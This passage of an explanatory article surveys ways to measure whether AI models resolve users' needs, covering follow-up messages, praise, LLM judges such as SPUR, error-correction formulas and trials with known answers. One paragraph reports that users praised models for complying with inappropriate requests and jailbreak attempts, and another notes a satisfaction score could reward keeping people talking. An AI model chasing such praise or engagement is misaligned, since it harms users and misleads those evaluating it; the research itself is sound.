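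See and Manning considered using the emotional tone of users' messages instead. They found that tone didn't always match the quality of the experience, because programs that measure tone tend not to separate feelings about the conversation from other feelings. In their example, a user was doing fine except that the cat had thrown up on the couch. Similarly, a traveller who has just missed a train will sound unhappy whatever the assistant tells her.

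### Questions that go deeper

Users can ask a deeper question after either a good answer or an incomplete one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, looked for patterns in the logs of Cue:, a conversational search engine from the Korean company Naver. They began in a laboratory, where 72 people tried tasks such as choosing a dishwasher for about $500. From 250 of the exchanges, they identified seven motives for asking a follow-up and eleven actions that people take in one. They then gave GPT-4 a prompt with examples and had it apply these labels. It agreed with human labels 74 per cent of the time on motives and 71 per cent on actions.

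The researchers next sampled 2,300 exchanges from the live service, each with a query, the reply and the user's next query. Eight trained evaluators rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply met the intent of the first query. Ratings were lower when the user then restated their meaning, reacted to the reply, or removed or replaced a condition in their query. Replies that led users to restate their meaning tended to contain too little information, while replies that drew a reaction scored poorly for trustworthiness.

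Requests for more information didn't stand out in this way. Kim, Choi and colleagues suggest that these users were generally satisfied but still lacked some of what they needed. That is plausible, but the ratings came from outside evaluators, who may not notice what is missing. The researchers also removed 239 exchanges in which the intent was unclear or the engine had failed completely, so the results don't cover what people write after the worst answers.

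An evaluator can often resolve the ambiguity by asking whether a complete answer to the original need would have included what the user now wants. If the assistant has correctly told the traveller that she can claim €20, and she asks how long the railway has to pay, she is following up on a good answer. If it has told her only that refunds are often possible, and she asks whether it matters that she used a booking site, she is asking for something the answer should have included. Both messages ask for more detail on the same subject, so a program that sorts messages by form would label them the same way.

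Kim, Choi and colleagues looked only at consecutive pairs of messages, but the next few messages may show whether the user got what they needed. Someone choosing a dishwasher may ask about price, then noise, then size, and be happy with every answer. Someone else may ask the same three questions because the assistant keeps recommending machines that don't fit the kitchen. A reader who sees only one pair can't tell these users apart.

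### Thanks and praise

"Thanks" is better evidence than silence but, like Intercom's confirmed resolutions, it doesn't prove that the assistant met the need. The traveller might confirm her refund by phone and then return to the chat to write "great, thanks". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise assistants' answers, gives each follow-up message one of four labels. It notes that checking done outside the chat may appear as either acceptance or a challenge, depending on what the user writes afterwards.

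A product's design can also prompt users to say thanks. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes an experimental chat interface that suggests a thank-you message for the user to select. The experiment tested whether sending this message makes people rate the previous reply more highly. Whether or not it does, adding such a button could increase the number of thanks without any change in the answers, so evaluators have reason to be careful when interpreting that number.

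Praise can reward an assistant for doing harm. Liu, Zhang and Choi sampled 1,000 user messages that came before praise, 1,000 that came before negative feedback and 1,000 at random from each of two chat collections, WildChat and LMSYS. In LMSYS, people were mostly testing models against each other. In both collections, the messages that came before praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read these messages and found that users tended to praise the assistant for going along with inappropriate requests. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were attempts at *jailbreaking*, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it.

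WildChat was more reassuring in one respect, because the requests that led to praise were of higher average quality than the others. Perhaps users were pleased to get good answers to specific, difficult questions. The meaning of praise therefore depends on who is using the assistant and why, and a team should read a sample of praised conversations before counting them as successes.

### Learning from negative feedback

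Because of these problems with praise, Liu, Zhang and Choi concentrated on negative feedback when they tested whether follow-ups could improve a model. To find it, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On fully labelled conversations, 61 per cent of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36 per cent of the messages that did. By the researchers' own counts, at least three in five labelled messages contained feedback, so flagging every message would have been about as precise and missed nothing. In an easier test, with short excerpts that all ended in feedback, the model found 69 per cent. Newer models can probably do better, but anyone who uses one should test it on whole conversations.

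The team then had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to the messages whose original replies had drawn negative feedback. It wrote one version from the user's first message alone and another after also seeing the original reply and the user's reaction. If the traveller had complained that the original reply ignored her second ticket, this latter version could address that ticket.

The researchers trained two older models on 20,000 conversations at a time and tested them on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people for the purpose. WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, with data from WildChat:

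| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original replies, with praise as a reward and negative feedback as a penalty | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New replies to random messages | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to messages that had led to negative feedback | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the feedback in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The users' feedback helped most on the short questions and did most harm on the complex ones in WildBench, where it left the model worse than before training. Across both models and both collections of chats, replies written with the feedback in view did worse on WildBench than either kind of reply written without it. Liu, Zhang and Choi hypothesize that, because WildBench requests already have clear instructions, training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow those instructions less closely. Another possible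 explanation, given how the detector performed, is that many of the messages it flagged as complaints were not complaints.

They also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new reply for LMSYS. Given only the user's first message, the model scored the reply written with the feedback higher 19 per cent of the time. Given the follow-up as well, it did so 48 per cent of the time, which removed most of the disadvantage. A reward model that scores a reply against the first message alone can therefore mark it down for addressing what the user turned out to want.

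### Good, bad and unknown in ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied this kind of measure to a representative sample of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. A language model read the user's next message and labelled the exchange good, bad or unknown. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 (Solveo, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*) and more than four times as common by mid-2025 (eDiscovery Today, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). The ratio was about seven to one for self-expression, but only about two to one for technical help and for images and other media.

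The ratio of good to bad exchanges leaves out the unknown ones, so a ratio of four to one does not mean that the assistant succeeded 80 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of exchanges were unknown, 16 per cent would be good and 4 per cent bad, and the assistant could have helped in anywhere from 16 to 96 per cent of cases. The ratio can also rise without any improvement if users who once complained start leaving without a word.

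Differences between topics are difficult to interpret for the same reason. When code fails, the programmer often comes back with the error message, which counts as bad, but a person who gets poor advice about a friendship may not find out for months. Technical help fell from nearly 12 per cent of messages to about 5 per cent over a year, which would raise the overall ratio slightly even if each topic's ratio stayed the same. Growth in image requests, which have a similarly low ratio, would lower it again.

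The evidence that the labels are accurate is mixed. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study's methods, reports that the researchers checked their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations. Human annotators agreed moderately well on the topic of a conversation (kappa = 0.46) but hardly at all on the quality of the exchange (kappa = 0.13).

The annotators may still have agreed on most exchanges. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is very common, because annotators who nearly always choose it will often agree by chance. If two annotators each marked 90 per cent of exchanges as unknown and divided the rest equally between good and bad, chance agreement would be 81.5 per cent, and a kappa of 0.13 would mean they agreed on about 84 per cent. They would still agree poorly on which exchanges were good or bad, and the ratio depends only on those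 exchanges.

Users' ratings give the measure some support. In a passage quoted by National Review, Chatterji and colleagues write that messages asking for information or advice score higher than other kinds, both on the classifier and in direct feedback from users. So the measure can pick up at least one broad difference between kinds of use, but this agreement doesn't show that either the classifier or the feedback is right about how many people got what they needed.

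### Estimating resolution among silent users

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations, each with one need. 40 end in thanks, 160 end in a complaint, and in the other 800 the user stops writing. If thanks always means that the need was met and a complaint always means that it wasn't, the resolution rate could be as low as 4 per cent, if none of the silent users got what they needed, or as high as 84 per cent, if all of them did. A team can narrow this range by asking a random sample of the silent users whether they got what they needed.

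The team picks 100 of the 800 silent users at random and asks each whether the assistant gave them the information they needed. All of them answer, and 60 say yes. The estimate is

Resolution rate = 0.04 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.52

or 52 per cent. Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error of the 60 per cent is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049. Multiplying by 0.80, because silent users are 80 per cent of the total, and by 1.96, for a 95 per cent confidence interval, gives 0.077. The rate is therefore 52 per cent, give or take about 8 points. Asking 400 people instead of 100 would at least halve the margin.

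Non-response can bias this estimate, as it can any survey. Suppose 60 per cent of the silent users really did get what they needed, and the team writes to 200 of them, 120 who were helped and 80 who weren't. Exactly 100 people reply in each of these cases:

| Who is more likely to reply | Helped users who reply | Other users who reply | Share saying yes | Estimated resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
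| Neither group | 60 of 120 | 40 of 80 | 60% | 52% |
| People the assistant helped | 72 of 120 | 28 of 80 | 72% | 62% |
| People it didn't help | 48 of 120 | 52 of 80 | 48% | 42% |

The usual margin of error would be 7 or 8 points in every row, so in the last two rows the interval would miss the true rate of 52 per cent. The team can't tell from the replies which row it is in, but it can work out how far the missing answers could move the result. If 100 of the 200 people reply and 60 say yes, the number helped lies between 60 and 160 of the 200, which puts the overall rate between 28 and 68 per cent before allowing for sampling error. This range is half as wide as the original, and each further reply narrows it.

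The team should also question some of the users who thanked the assistant or complained. Suppose it finds that 36 of the 40 who said thanks had what they needed, and so did 24 of the 160 who complained. Some of those who complained were only angry with the railway. Adding the 480 silent users whose needs were resolved gives 540, or 54 per cent of all users. The correction is small here because most users were silent, but it would matter more for an assistant whose users complain often.

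## Using a language model to judge the whole conversation

A follow-up message is evidence about only one reply, and many users never send one. A *language-model judge*, a language model prompted to label or score a transcript, can read the whole thread and label every conversation, including those without a follow-up. It can also read a million transcripts, too many for a team of annotators. But people have to check some of its labels to find out how often they are right.

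### From a question to a rate

A team that wants a resolution rate from a judge can work in five steps.

1. Write the question. A team that has already defined resolution can ask whether the conversation meets that definition, and have the judge choose from the same labels.
2. Decide what the judge sees. If it sees only the traveller's messages, it can spot her complaint but not the cause. If it sees the replies too, it can notice that nobody asked who sold her the tickets. To tell whether a promise of €80 is correct, it also needs the regulation and the details of her tickets. It shouldn't see the assistant's name or any rating she left, because either could influence the label.
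3. Have people label a few hundred randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's answers.
4. Use half of these to improve the question and the other half to count the judge's errors. If the team uses the same conversations for both, the judge will look more accurate than it is, because the team has chosen the wording that suits those conversations.
5. Run the judge on all the conversations and correct the total for its errors.

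Published judges differ mainly in the first two steps.

### Twenty signs of satisfaction

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SPUR that takes its questions from conversations users have already rated. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, had 50,000 anonymized conversations with Bing Copilot, each with the user's thumbs up or thumbs down. SPUR learned from about 400 of them in three stages, all using GPT-4.

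In the first stage, GPT-4 reads a conversation and the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, then lists up to three ways the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It has to base the list on the conversation, can't cite the rating as a reason, and may answer that it found none.

The second stage condenses the reasons, 100 at a time. GPT-4 reduces the first batch to a list of up to ten, adds that list to the next batch, condenses again, and continues to the end. It does this separately for satisfaction and dissatisfaction. These are the lists for Copilot, slightly shortened:

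| Signs of satisfaction | Signs of dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| Thanks or compliments the assistant | Repeats the request |
| Uses positive words, punctuation or emoticons | Points out an error that the assistant doesn't acknowledge |
| Has a long conversation on varied topics | Uses a negative tone |
| Asks follow-up questions out of curiosity | Changes topic abruptly |
| Shows no frustration | Expects images, links or charts and gets none |
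| Accepts suggestions | Ignores the assistant's questions and suggestions |
| Shares personal details | Gets a vague or irrelevant answer |
| Requests tasks that suit the assistant's abilities | Gets a long or confusing answer |
| Corrects mistakes politely | Stops abruptly with the request unmet |
| Enjoys the answers and learns from them | Wanted something more personal or creative |

In the third stage, GPT-4 reads a new conversation and answers yes or no for each sign. For every yes, it gives a score from 1 to 10 for how much the sign is likely to affect the user's satisfaction, and every no counts as 0. The result is

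R = (sum of the ten satisfaction scores) − (sum of the ten dissatisfaction scores)

so R can be anywhere from −100 to 100.

With invented numbers, the traveller's conversation might gain 4 points for her follow-up question and 3 for a suitable request, but lose 5 because she repeats herself, 3 because she sounds annoyed, 8 for vague answers and 7 because her request is unmet. R is then 7 − 23 = −16, which seems fair. If the assistant instead wrongly promises her €80, she might thank it (8), use positive words (5), show no frustration (6) and accept its suggestion (6), so R is 25. If it correctly tells her that nobody owes her anything and she replies that this is outrageous, the conversation might gain 3 for a suitable request and lose 8 for her negative tone, so R is −5.

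The wrong answer gets the best score of the three because the prompt tells GPT-4 to evaluate the user's words and to use the assistant's replies only for context. R therefore measures how satisfied the user seemed, and a team shouldn't report it as a resolution rate.

Some of the signs would also be odd goals for an assistant. A long conversation counts in the assistant's favour, and so does a polite correction, even though the user is correcting a mistake. Lin and colleagues found that all 20 signs were associated with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users who make polite corrections may well be satisfied overall. But tuning an assistant to raise R would reward it for keeping people talking.

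The lists also depend on the product. For a booking chatbot, eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction were new, including failed bookings, false confirmations and users having to ask for basic details the system should have offered. SPUR predicted satisfaction in these conversations about 21 per cent better with the chatbot's own lists than with Copilot's. On two other collections, it did 9 to 10 per cent better with their own lists than with Copilot's. A railway would probably get the best results from a list learned from its own conversations.

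### How well SPUR predicts a thumb

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 40,000 Copilot conversations and on three smaller collections of task-oriented dialogues. They report *weighted F1*. For one label, such as "satisfied", precision is the share of conversations given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share deserving it that receive it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The weighted version averages the F1 of each label according to how common the label is. These are the results, out of 100:

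| Method | Bing Copilot | MWOZ (booking) | SGD (various tasks) | ReDial (films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 without a list | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 with two rated examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4 with a list written by hand | 57.7 | 38.1 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| An open reward model | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |

SPUR did best on all four. GPT-4 did worse with two examples than with none, and Lin and colleagues think this is because two examples cover too few of the ways people express themselves and bias the decision. The hand-written list did even worse on three of the four, which is a reason to try having no rubric before writing a long one from intuition.

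SPUR's advantage over unguided GPT-4 looks smaller in accuracy. It predicted the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating correctly 77 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for unguided GPT-4. Always guessing the more common rating would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. *CAUSE*, a study of how to test such predictors, warns that the usual collections of task-oriented dialogues are heavily skewed towards satisfied users, so a predictor can score well on them while missing most dissatisfied users.

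The first preprint, *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation* (2024), gave different numbers: 77.4 for SPUR, 74.1 for unguided GPT-4 and 17.8 for the reward model. Microsoft's blog post *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)* repeats these figures and concludes that open reward models can't be used as a proxy for user satisfaction.

We can learn little from the reward model's strikingly low weighted F1 of 17.8. In the preprint, the model was right 34.6 per cent of the time, with a weighted precision of 11.9 per cent, which are the figures for a program that gives every conversation the less common label. If 34.6 per cent of conversations deserve that label, its F1 is 2 × 0.346 / 1.346 = 0.514, the other label's F1 is 0, and the weighted average is 0.346 × 0.514 = 0.178. Always giving the more common label would have scored about 57.

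The likely cause is a badly placed cut-off. A reward model's scores are only relative, so an evaluator has to decide which score separates satisfied users from dissatisfied ones, and a bad choice puts every conversation on the same side. A fairer test would have measured how often the reward model scored a satisfied user's conversation higher than a dissatisfied user's, as Liang and colleagues did with their model.

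The final paper's weighted F1 of 52.7 can't be right either. Weighted F1 can't exceed the average of weighted precision and recall, which the paper gives as 43.6 and 52.0, for an average of 47.8. The reward model was also small and old, even for 2024. These problems make the experiment weak evidence about the reward models that companies use now. Lin and colleagues also argue that reward models learn from outside raters rather than from the people in the conversation, and that objection doesn't depend on the score.

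All the Copilot labels came from people who chose to click a thumb, so they have the same self-selection problem as any survey. Lin and colleagues found a sign of this when they compared a week of thumbs with what users wrote, as users gave more of their praise by clicking and more of their criticism in words. So a judge that predicts thumbs well may do less well on dissatisfied users who never click.

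The researchers needed something cheaper than GPT-4 to find praise and criticism in that week's traffic, since Copilot had already had more than 5 billion conversations. They had GPT-4 label a set of conversations for gratitude and for negative feedback, then trained a simple classifier to predict each label. Given one conversation with gratitude and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly 97.5 per cent of the time. The figure for negative feedback was 91.6 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for a standard program that measures emotional tone. This method makes labelling affordable, but the classifiers reproduce GPT-4's mistakes and make additional ones.

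### Asking whether the task succeeded

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, asked their judge more directly whether the assistant had completed the task. They used a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million records from its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. All came from one week in November 2025. The judge, a version of Claude, labelled 67 per cent of the conversations successful but only 49 per cent of the API records.

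Each API record is a single prompt and reply, because the data doesn't link requests to one another, and some records come from the middle of longer sessions. Appel and colleagues suggest that conversations may succeed more often because users can clarify and correct course. The mix of tasks also matters, since API customers do more programming. But that probably doesn't explain a rate as low as 49 per cent, because the judge passed 61 per cent of conversations in a large group about developing and debugging software.

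Part of the gap may come from splitting up the sessions, which can raise or lower the rate. If the traveller's conversation were split into three records, the judge could easily pass the second, where she asks how to claim and the assistant lists the steps, even though the whole conversation doesn't resolve what she needed to know. If a program took ten exchanges to write, the judge might see one unfinished step and fail it, even though the finished program works. Because the two rates come from different kinds of evidence, the 18-point difference between them doesn't measure how much conversation helps.

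Appel and colleagues chose the wording of their questions by comparing the judge's answers to several versions of each with a human researcher's ratings. For task success, a simple question produced closer agreement with the researcher than an elaborate one, possibly because a complex question gives the judge more conditions to misapply. They also tried having the judge reason in writing before it answered, but kept this only for estimating how long a task takes and how much autonomy the assistant has. The test was small and used transcripts in which users had given feedback, because the company had permission to read those. It therefore has the same self-selection problem as thumbs ratings. For the API, the researchers used internal and synthetic data. They call the measures directionally accurate and warn against treating any of them as exact.

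That is a reasonable standard for comparing kinds of task. The judge passed 78 per cent of conversations about managing everyday life and 61 per cent of those about software, and a 17-point gap probably reflects a real difference. Small changes over time are harder to trust, because the judge is a newer model than the one in Anthropic's previous report. Appel and colleagues note that different models can label the same data differently, though they usually found the effect modest. A team that upgrades its judge should run the new one on some of last year's conversations before reporting a trend.

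Anthropic's March report, *Learning curves* (2026), used the same measure to compare users. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Some of the gap came from the tasks they brought, because within the same narrowly defined task it was about 3 points. After further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country, it was about 4. Anthropic prefers the explanation that people get better at using the assistant, but accepts that those who got poor results may have left. Experienced users may also write conversations that look more successful to the judge.

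The mix of conversations had also changed since November. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, and coursework fell from 19 to 12. If ten per cent of all conversations moved from software to everyday life, the overall success rate would rise by 1.7 points at the earlier rates, even if the assistant had not improved at any task. A team can avoid this distortion by reporting each kind of task separately or recalculating the total with last year's mix.

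In June, Anthropic added a label for what each conversation produces, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. The judge found such output in 93 per cent of conversations. The Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains, Learning Benefits* (2026) described these as conversations "producing useful outcomes", which is a much stronger claim. All three replies to the traveller would count as output, because explanations and guidance are two of the label's most common categories.

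The June report also describes how more people now hand the assistant a long task and leave it to work. The typical conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products, but only a single message from the user in Claude Code, a tool for delegating work to the model. This change will make judging harder, because a method like SPUR relies on what the user writes along the way, and these sessions contain almost none of that. The judge would have to examine the work itself, or someone would have to ask the user.

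Microsoft's blog post is one of the few sources to compare satisfaction with completion. Among Copilot conversations where the assistant had at least partly completed the task, SPUR satisfaction scores were generally higher for more demanding tasks. Partly completing a task that involved creating something raised the score more than twice as much as partly completing one that only involved understanding something. Average satisfaction could therefore rise because users bring harder tasks, even if the assistant completes no more tasks than before.

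### Judging for a particular user

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a crude test of a judge, and a judge that agrees with a researcher may not agree with the user. Wang and colleagues could run a more demanding test because the people in their study had rated nearly every reply themselves. They had judges score 6,474 replies to 90 of these users on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared those scores with the users' own. For general-purpose judges, which had no information about the user, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.21. Even the best judge's scores explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in users' scores.

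A judge with access to the user's earlier ratings did better. Before scoring a reply about travel, for example, it read that user's ratings of conversations about recipes, gifts and learning plans. It used them to write a short profile of what separated a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for that user. It then assessed whether the new reply crossed the first threshold and, if so, the second. After an adjustment for how generously each user rated, its scores correlated with the users' at 0.36, which accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation. It was also better at identifying replies that users rated 3 or lower, with an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.17 to 0.30 for the general-purpose judges.

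The adjustment works by rank. Suppose a user's past ratings were 20 per cent threes, 50 per cent fours and 30 per cent fives, and the judge has scored ten new replies. The two lowest-scored replies become threes, the next five become fours and the top three become fives. This corrects for a judge that scores lower or higher than the user would, but it assumes that the new replies are, on average, as good as the old ones. A team that adjusted every month's scores this way would see no change in its average score even if the assistant improved or got worse. Wang and colleagues use fixed reference distributions when they compare assistants, so that differences between the assistants still show in the scores.

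Judges may still be useful for measuring resolution despite these low correlations. All the judges in the main test ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. In a smaller test with 20 users, where the judge still had the user's history, switching to the stronger GPT-5.4-mini raised agreement from 0.34 to 0.42 on a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily. Most of the ratings were fours and fives, which leaves little variation to predict. Users were rating their satisfaction, and a judge that predicts satisfaction poorly could still be good at noticing that nobody had asked about a ticket.

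One of the general-purpose judges was modelled on SPUR. Its correlation of 0.13 was one of the lowest, but its F1 of 0.30 for dissatisfied replies was the highest in the group. It was at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues had used GPT-4 because smaller models struggled to score the signs accurately, and they had designed SPUR for whole conversations. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which presents a rival method, also found that SPUR did relatively poorly on single messages.

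Wang and colleagues describe their judge as a way to screen assistants before recruiting people to try them, not as a replacement for those people. Giving the judge the user's history may help less when the user's need has a definite answer than it did for these planning tasks. To assess whether the traveller can claim €20, for example, the judge would need a record of which tickets she bought, but not of her taste in replies.

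### Correcting the total

Suppose people and the judge each label the same 300 randomly chosen conversations. To keep the arithmetic simple, the only labels are resolved and unresolved.

| | Judge says resolved | Judge says unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say resolved | 167 | 18 | 185 |
| People say unresolved | 34 | 81 | 115 |
| Total | 201 | 99 | 300 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly resolved conversations that the judge labels resolved, here 167 / 185, or about 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of truly unresolved conversations that it labels unresolved, here 81 / 115, or about 0.70. This judge is lenient, as it labels about 30% of the unresolved conversations resolved.

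The observed rate mixes correct passes with mistaken ones. If t is the true rate,

observed = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for t gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With an observed rate of 67 per cent, like the one for Claude.ai, and the sensitivity and specificity above, the true rate is (0.67 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.37 / 0.60, or 62 per cent. If specificity were 0.60 instead, the true rate would be 0.27 / 0.50, or 54 per cent. These error rates are assumptions for illustration, not measurements of Anthropic's judge. Lowering specificity by 0.10 lowers the estimate by 8 points in this example, so a judged success rate is hard to interpret without the judge's error rates.

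The judge's errors also make real changes look smaller. If the observed rate rises from 67 to 72 per cent the following month, the corrected rate rises from 62 to 70, because the observed rate moves by only 60 per cent of any change in the true rate (0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60). The closer the sum of sensitivity and specificity is to 1, the less informative the judge's verdicts are. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge passes resolved and unresolved conversations equally often, and the formula would divide by zero.

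Judging a million conversations doesn't make the corrected rate precise, because the error rates come from only 300. With this sample, the 62 per cent has a margin of about 7 points either way. Ignoring the judge and counting the 185 resolved conversations in the sample gives the same rate with a margin of about 5.5 points. For the month the sample comes from, the team can reduce the margin further by measuring how often each of the judge's labels was right. People found that 83 per cent of the conversations the judge passed were resolved, as were 18 per cent of those it failed. Weighting these figures by the overall shares the judge passed and failed gives 0.67 × 0.83 + 0.33 × 0.18, which is again 62 per cent, with a margin of about 4 points.

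For a single overall rate, the judge adds only a little to what 300 hand labels already show. It is more useful for finding failed conversations to read, comparing hundreds of topics that nobody has time to label, and tracking the rate in months without a new sample. The correction formula is meant for those later months, because sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when the share of resolved needs changes, while the 83 and 18 per cent can't. But sensitivity and specificity will stay the same only if the conversations are otherwise similar. A corrected rate below zero or above 100 per cent is a clear sign that they aren't. This judge would pass about 30 per cent of conversations even if none were resolved, so an observed rate of 25 per cent would mean that its error rates had changed or that the original sample was too small.

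The judge's error rates can also differ between the groups a team wants to compare. Suppose new and long-standing users both resolve 60 per cent of their needs, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.70 for new users, their observed rate is 0.54 + 0.12, or 66 per cent. If it is 0.575 for long-standing users, perhaps because their failed conversations end more tidily, their observed rate is 0.54 + 0.17, or 71 per cent. The observed rates then differ by 5 points, as much as Anthropic found, even though both groups resolved the same share of their needs. There is no evidence that this happened in Anthropic's data, but a team could check by labelling a sample from each group. The same applies when comparing two assistants, because one's failed answers may sound more convincing than the other's.

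The formula also assumes the hand labels are correct, so it estimates the rate the labellers would have found if they had read every conversation. Labellers who haven't seen the traveller's tickets may accept the promise of €80, as the judge does. Their agreement will then raise the judge's measured specificity, and the corrected rate will still count her as helped.

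## Checking users' answers against known outcomes

A user can be as wrong about an answer as a judge or a labeller. If the traveller believes the promise of €80, she will say in any survey that she got what she needed, and an evaluator can catch the mistake only by knowing the right answer.

Evaluators usually give people tasks with known answers. Participants receive a description of a traveller's tickets and delay, use the assistant for as long as they like, and then write down who owes the traveller money and how much. The evaluator marks their answers against a key worked out from the relevant regulation. The assistant's replies don't count towards the mark, because participants can miss a correct answer that appears late in a reply.

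### Reported and verified resolution

Suppose 200 people do this, and the evaluator also asks whether they now have the information they needed. The numbers are invented.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say their need was met | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Say it wasn't | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 115 | 85 | 200 |

Reported resolution is 150 / 200, or 75 per cent. Verified resolution is 115 / 200, or 57.5 per cent. Of the 150 reported successes, 45 (30 per cent) are false. The verified figure includes ten people who were right but said their need wasn't met, perhaps because they doubted or disliked the answer. A strict team could exclude these ten from the verified count, because people who doubt an answer may not act on it, and report 105 / 200, or 52.5 per cent.

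Now suppose another 200 people use a second assistant that is quicker to admit uncertainty. This time 130 say their need was met, and 117 of them are right, as are 11 of the other 70. Reported resolution is 65 per cent and verified resolution is 64 per cent. The first assistant is therefore ten points higher on reported resolution but 6.5 points lower on verified resolution. With groups of this size, only the difference in reported resolution would be statistically significant, so a team that did no further analysis would have stronger evidence for the assistant whose users were less often right.

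The table also shows how accurate users' own reports are. Their sensitivity is 105 / 115, or 0.91, but their specificity is only 40 / 85, or 0.47, so more than half of the people with a wrong answer believe they have been helped. A team could put these figures into the correction formula for judges. If 80 per cent of live users say their need was met, the estimate is (0.80 + 0.47 − 1) / (0.91 + 0.47 − 1), or about 71 per cent. Because the denominator is small, each extra point in the survey moves the estimate by about 2.6 points. The correction assumes that people with their own problems misjudge answers as often as people with set tasks do.

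### Choosing between two cars

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, ran an experiment of this kind at Microsoft with 90 people. Participants imagined running a city delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The right answer each time was the SUV with more cargo space with the back seats folded down, relative to its length. Fifty-one participants were randomly assigned to use a search tool built on the language model GPT-3.5, and the rest used an ordinary search engine.

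The first four pairs came from eight popular cars. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the language model tended to give that car's cargo space with the seats up.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
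| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The two groups rated their results as about equally reliable, although more than half of the language-model group had chosen the wrong car.

The problem would not have been visible in the logs either. On the fifth pair, 23 people asked the language model one question, received a wrong answer and accepted it. Nobody who received a wrong measurement asked about it again, even though the figure was oddly small for a large car. A method that treats a rephrased question as a sign of failure would have counted these 23 as quick successes. All 11 people who asked four or more questions chose correctly, but a measure that penalises effort would have given them lower scores.

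The researchers picked the fifth pair for its difficulty, so the 47 per cent doesn't estimate how often such tools mislead people. Which tool does better overall depends on how often hard questions come up. On these figures, people would choose correctly more often with the search engine if more than about 6 per cent of questions were like the fifth. The three-point difference on the routine pairs could easily be chance, so the true threshold may be lower.

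In a second experiment, 120 people used GPT-3, an older model that let the researchers see the probability it assigned to each number it produced. Some participants saw measurements with a probability of 50 per cent or less highlighted in red. On the difficult pair, 26 per cent of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw only red highlights and 58 per cent of those who also saw the other measurements in green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw a red number and asked again.

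Highlighting more than doubled the share of right choices on the hard pair but didn't improve users' average rating of the experience. The average was 4.2 without highlighting, 3.9 with red only and 3.7 with both colours. Those differences weren't statistically significant, but a team that went by the ratings would have had no reason to add the highlights and perhaps a slight reason not to.

Experts have this problem too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each completed 16 rounds with a decision-support tool. The invitation didn't mention that the tool's answers or citations were wrong on some questions. The tool made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also made errors by following it. Not telling participants about the wrong items matters in a trial like this, because people who expect them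 will check more carefully than they would at work.

### Medical advice with and without a chatbot

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a larger trial with members of the public. According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, 1,298 people in Great Britain each received one of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain during pregnancy. They had to say what the illness might be and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they liked, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

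| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Person with a model | 34.5% at most | About 43% |
| Person with other aids | 47% | About 43% |

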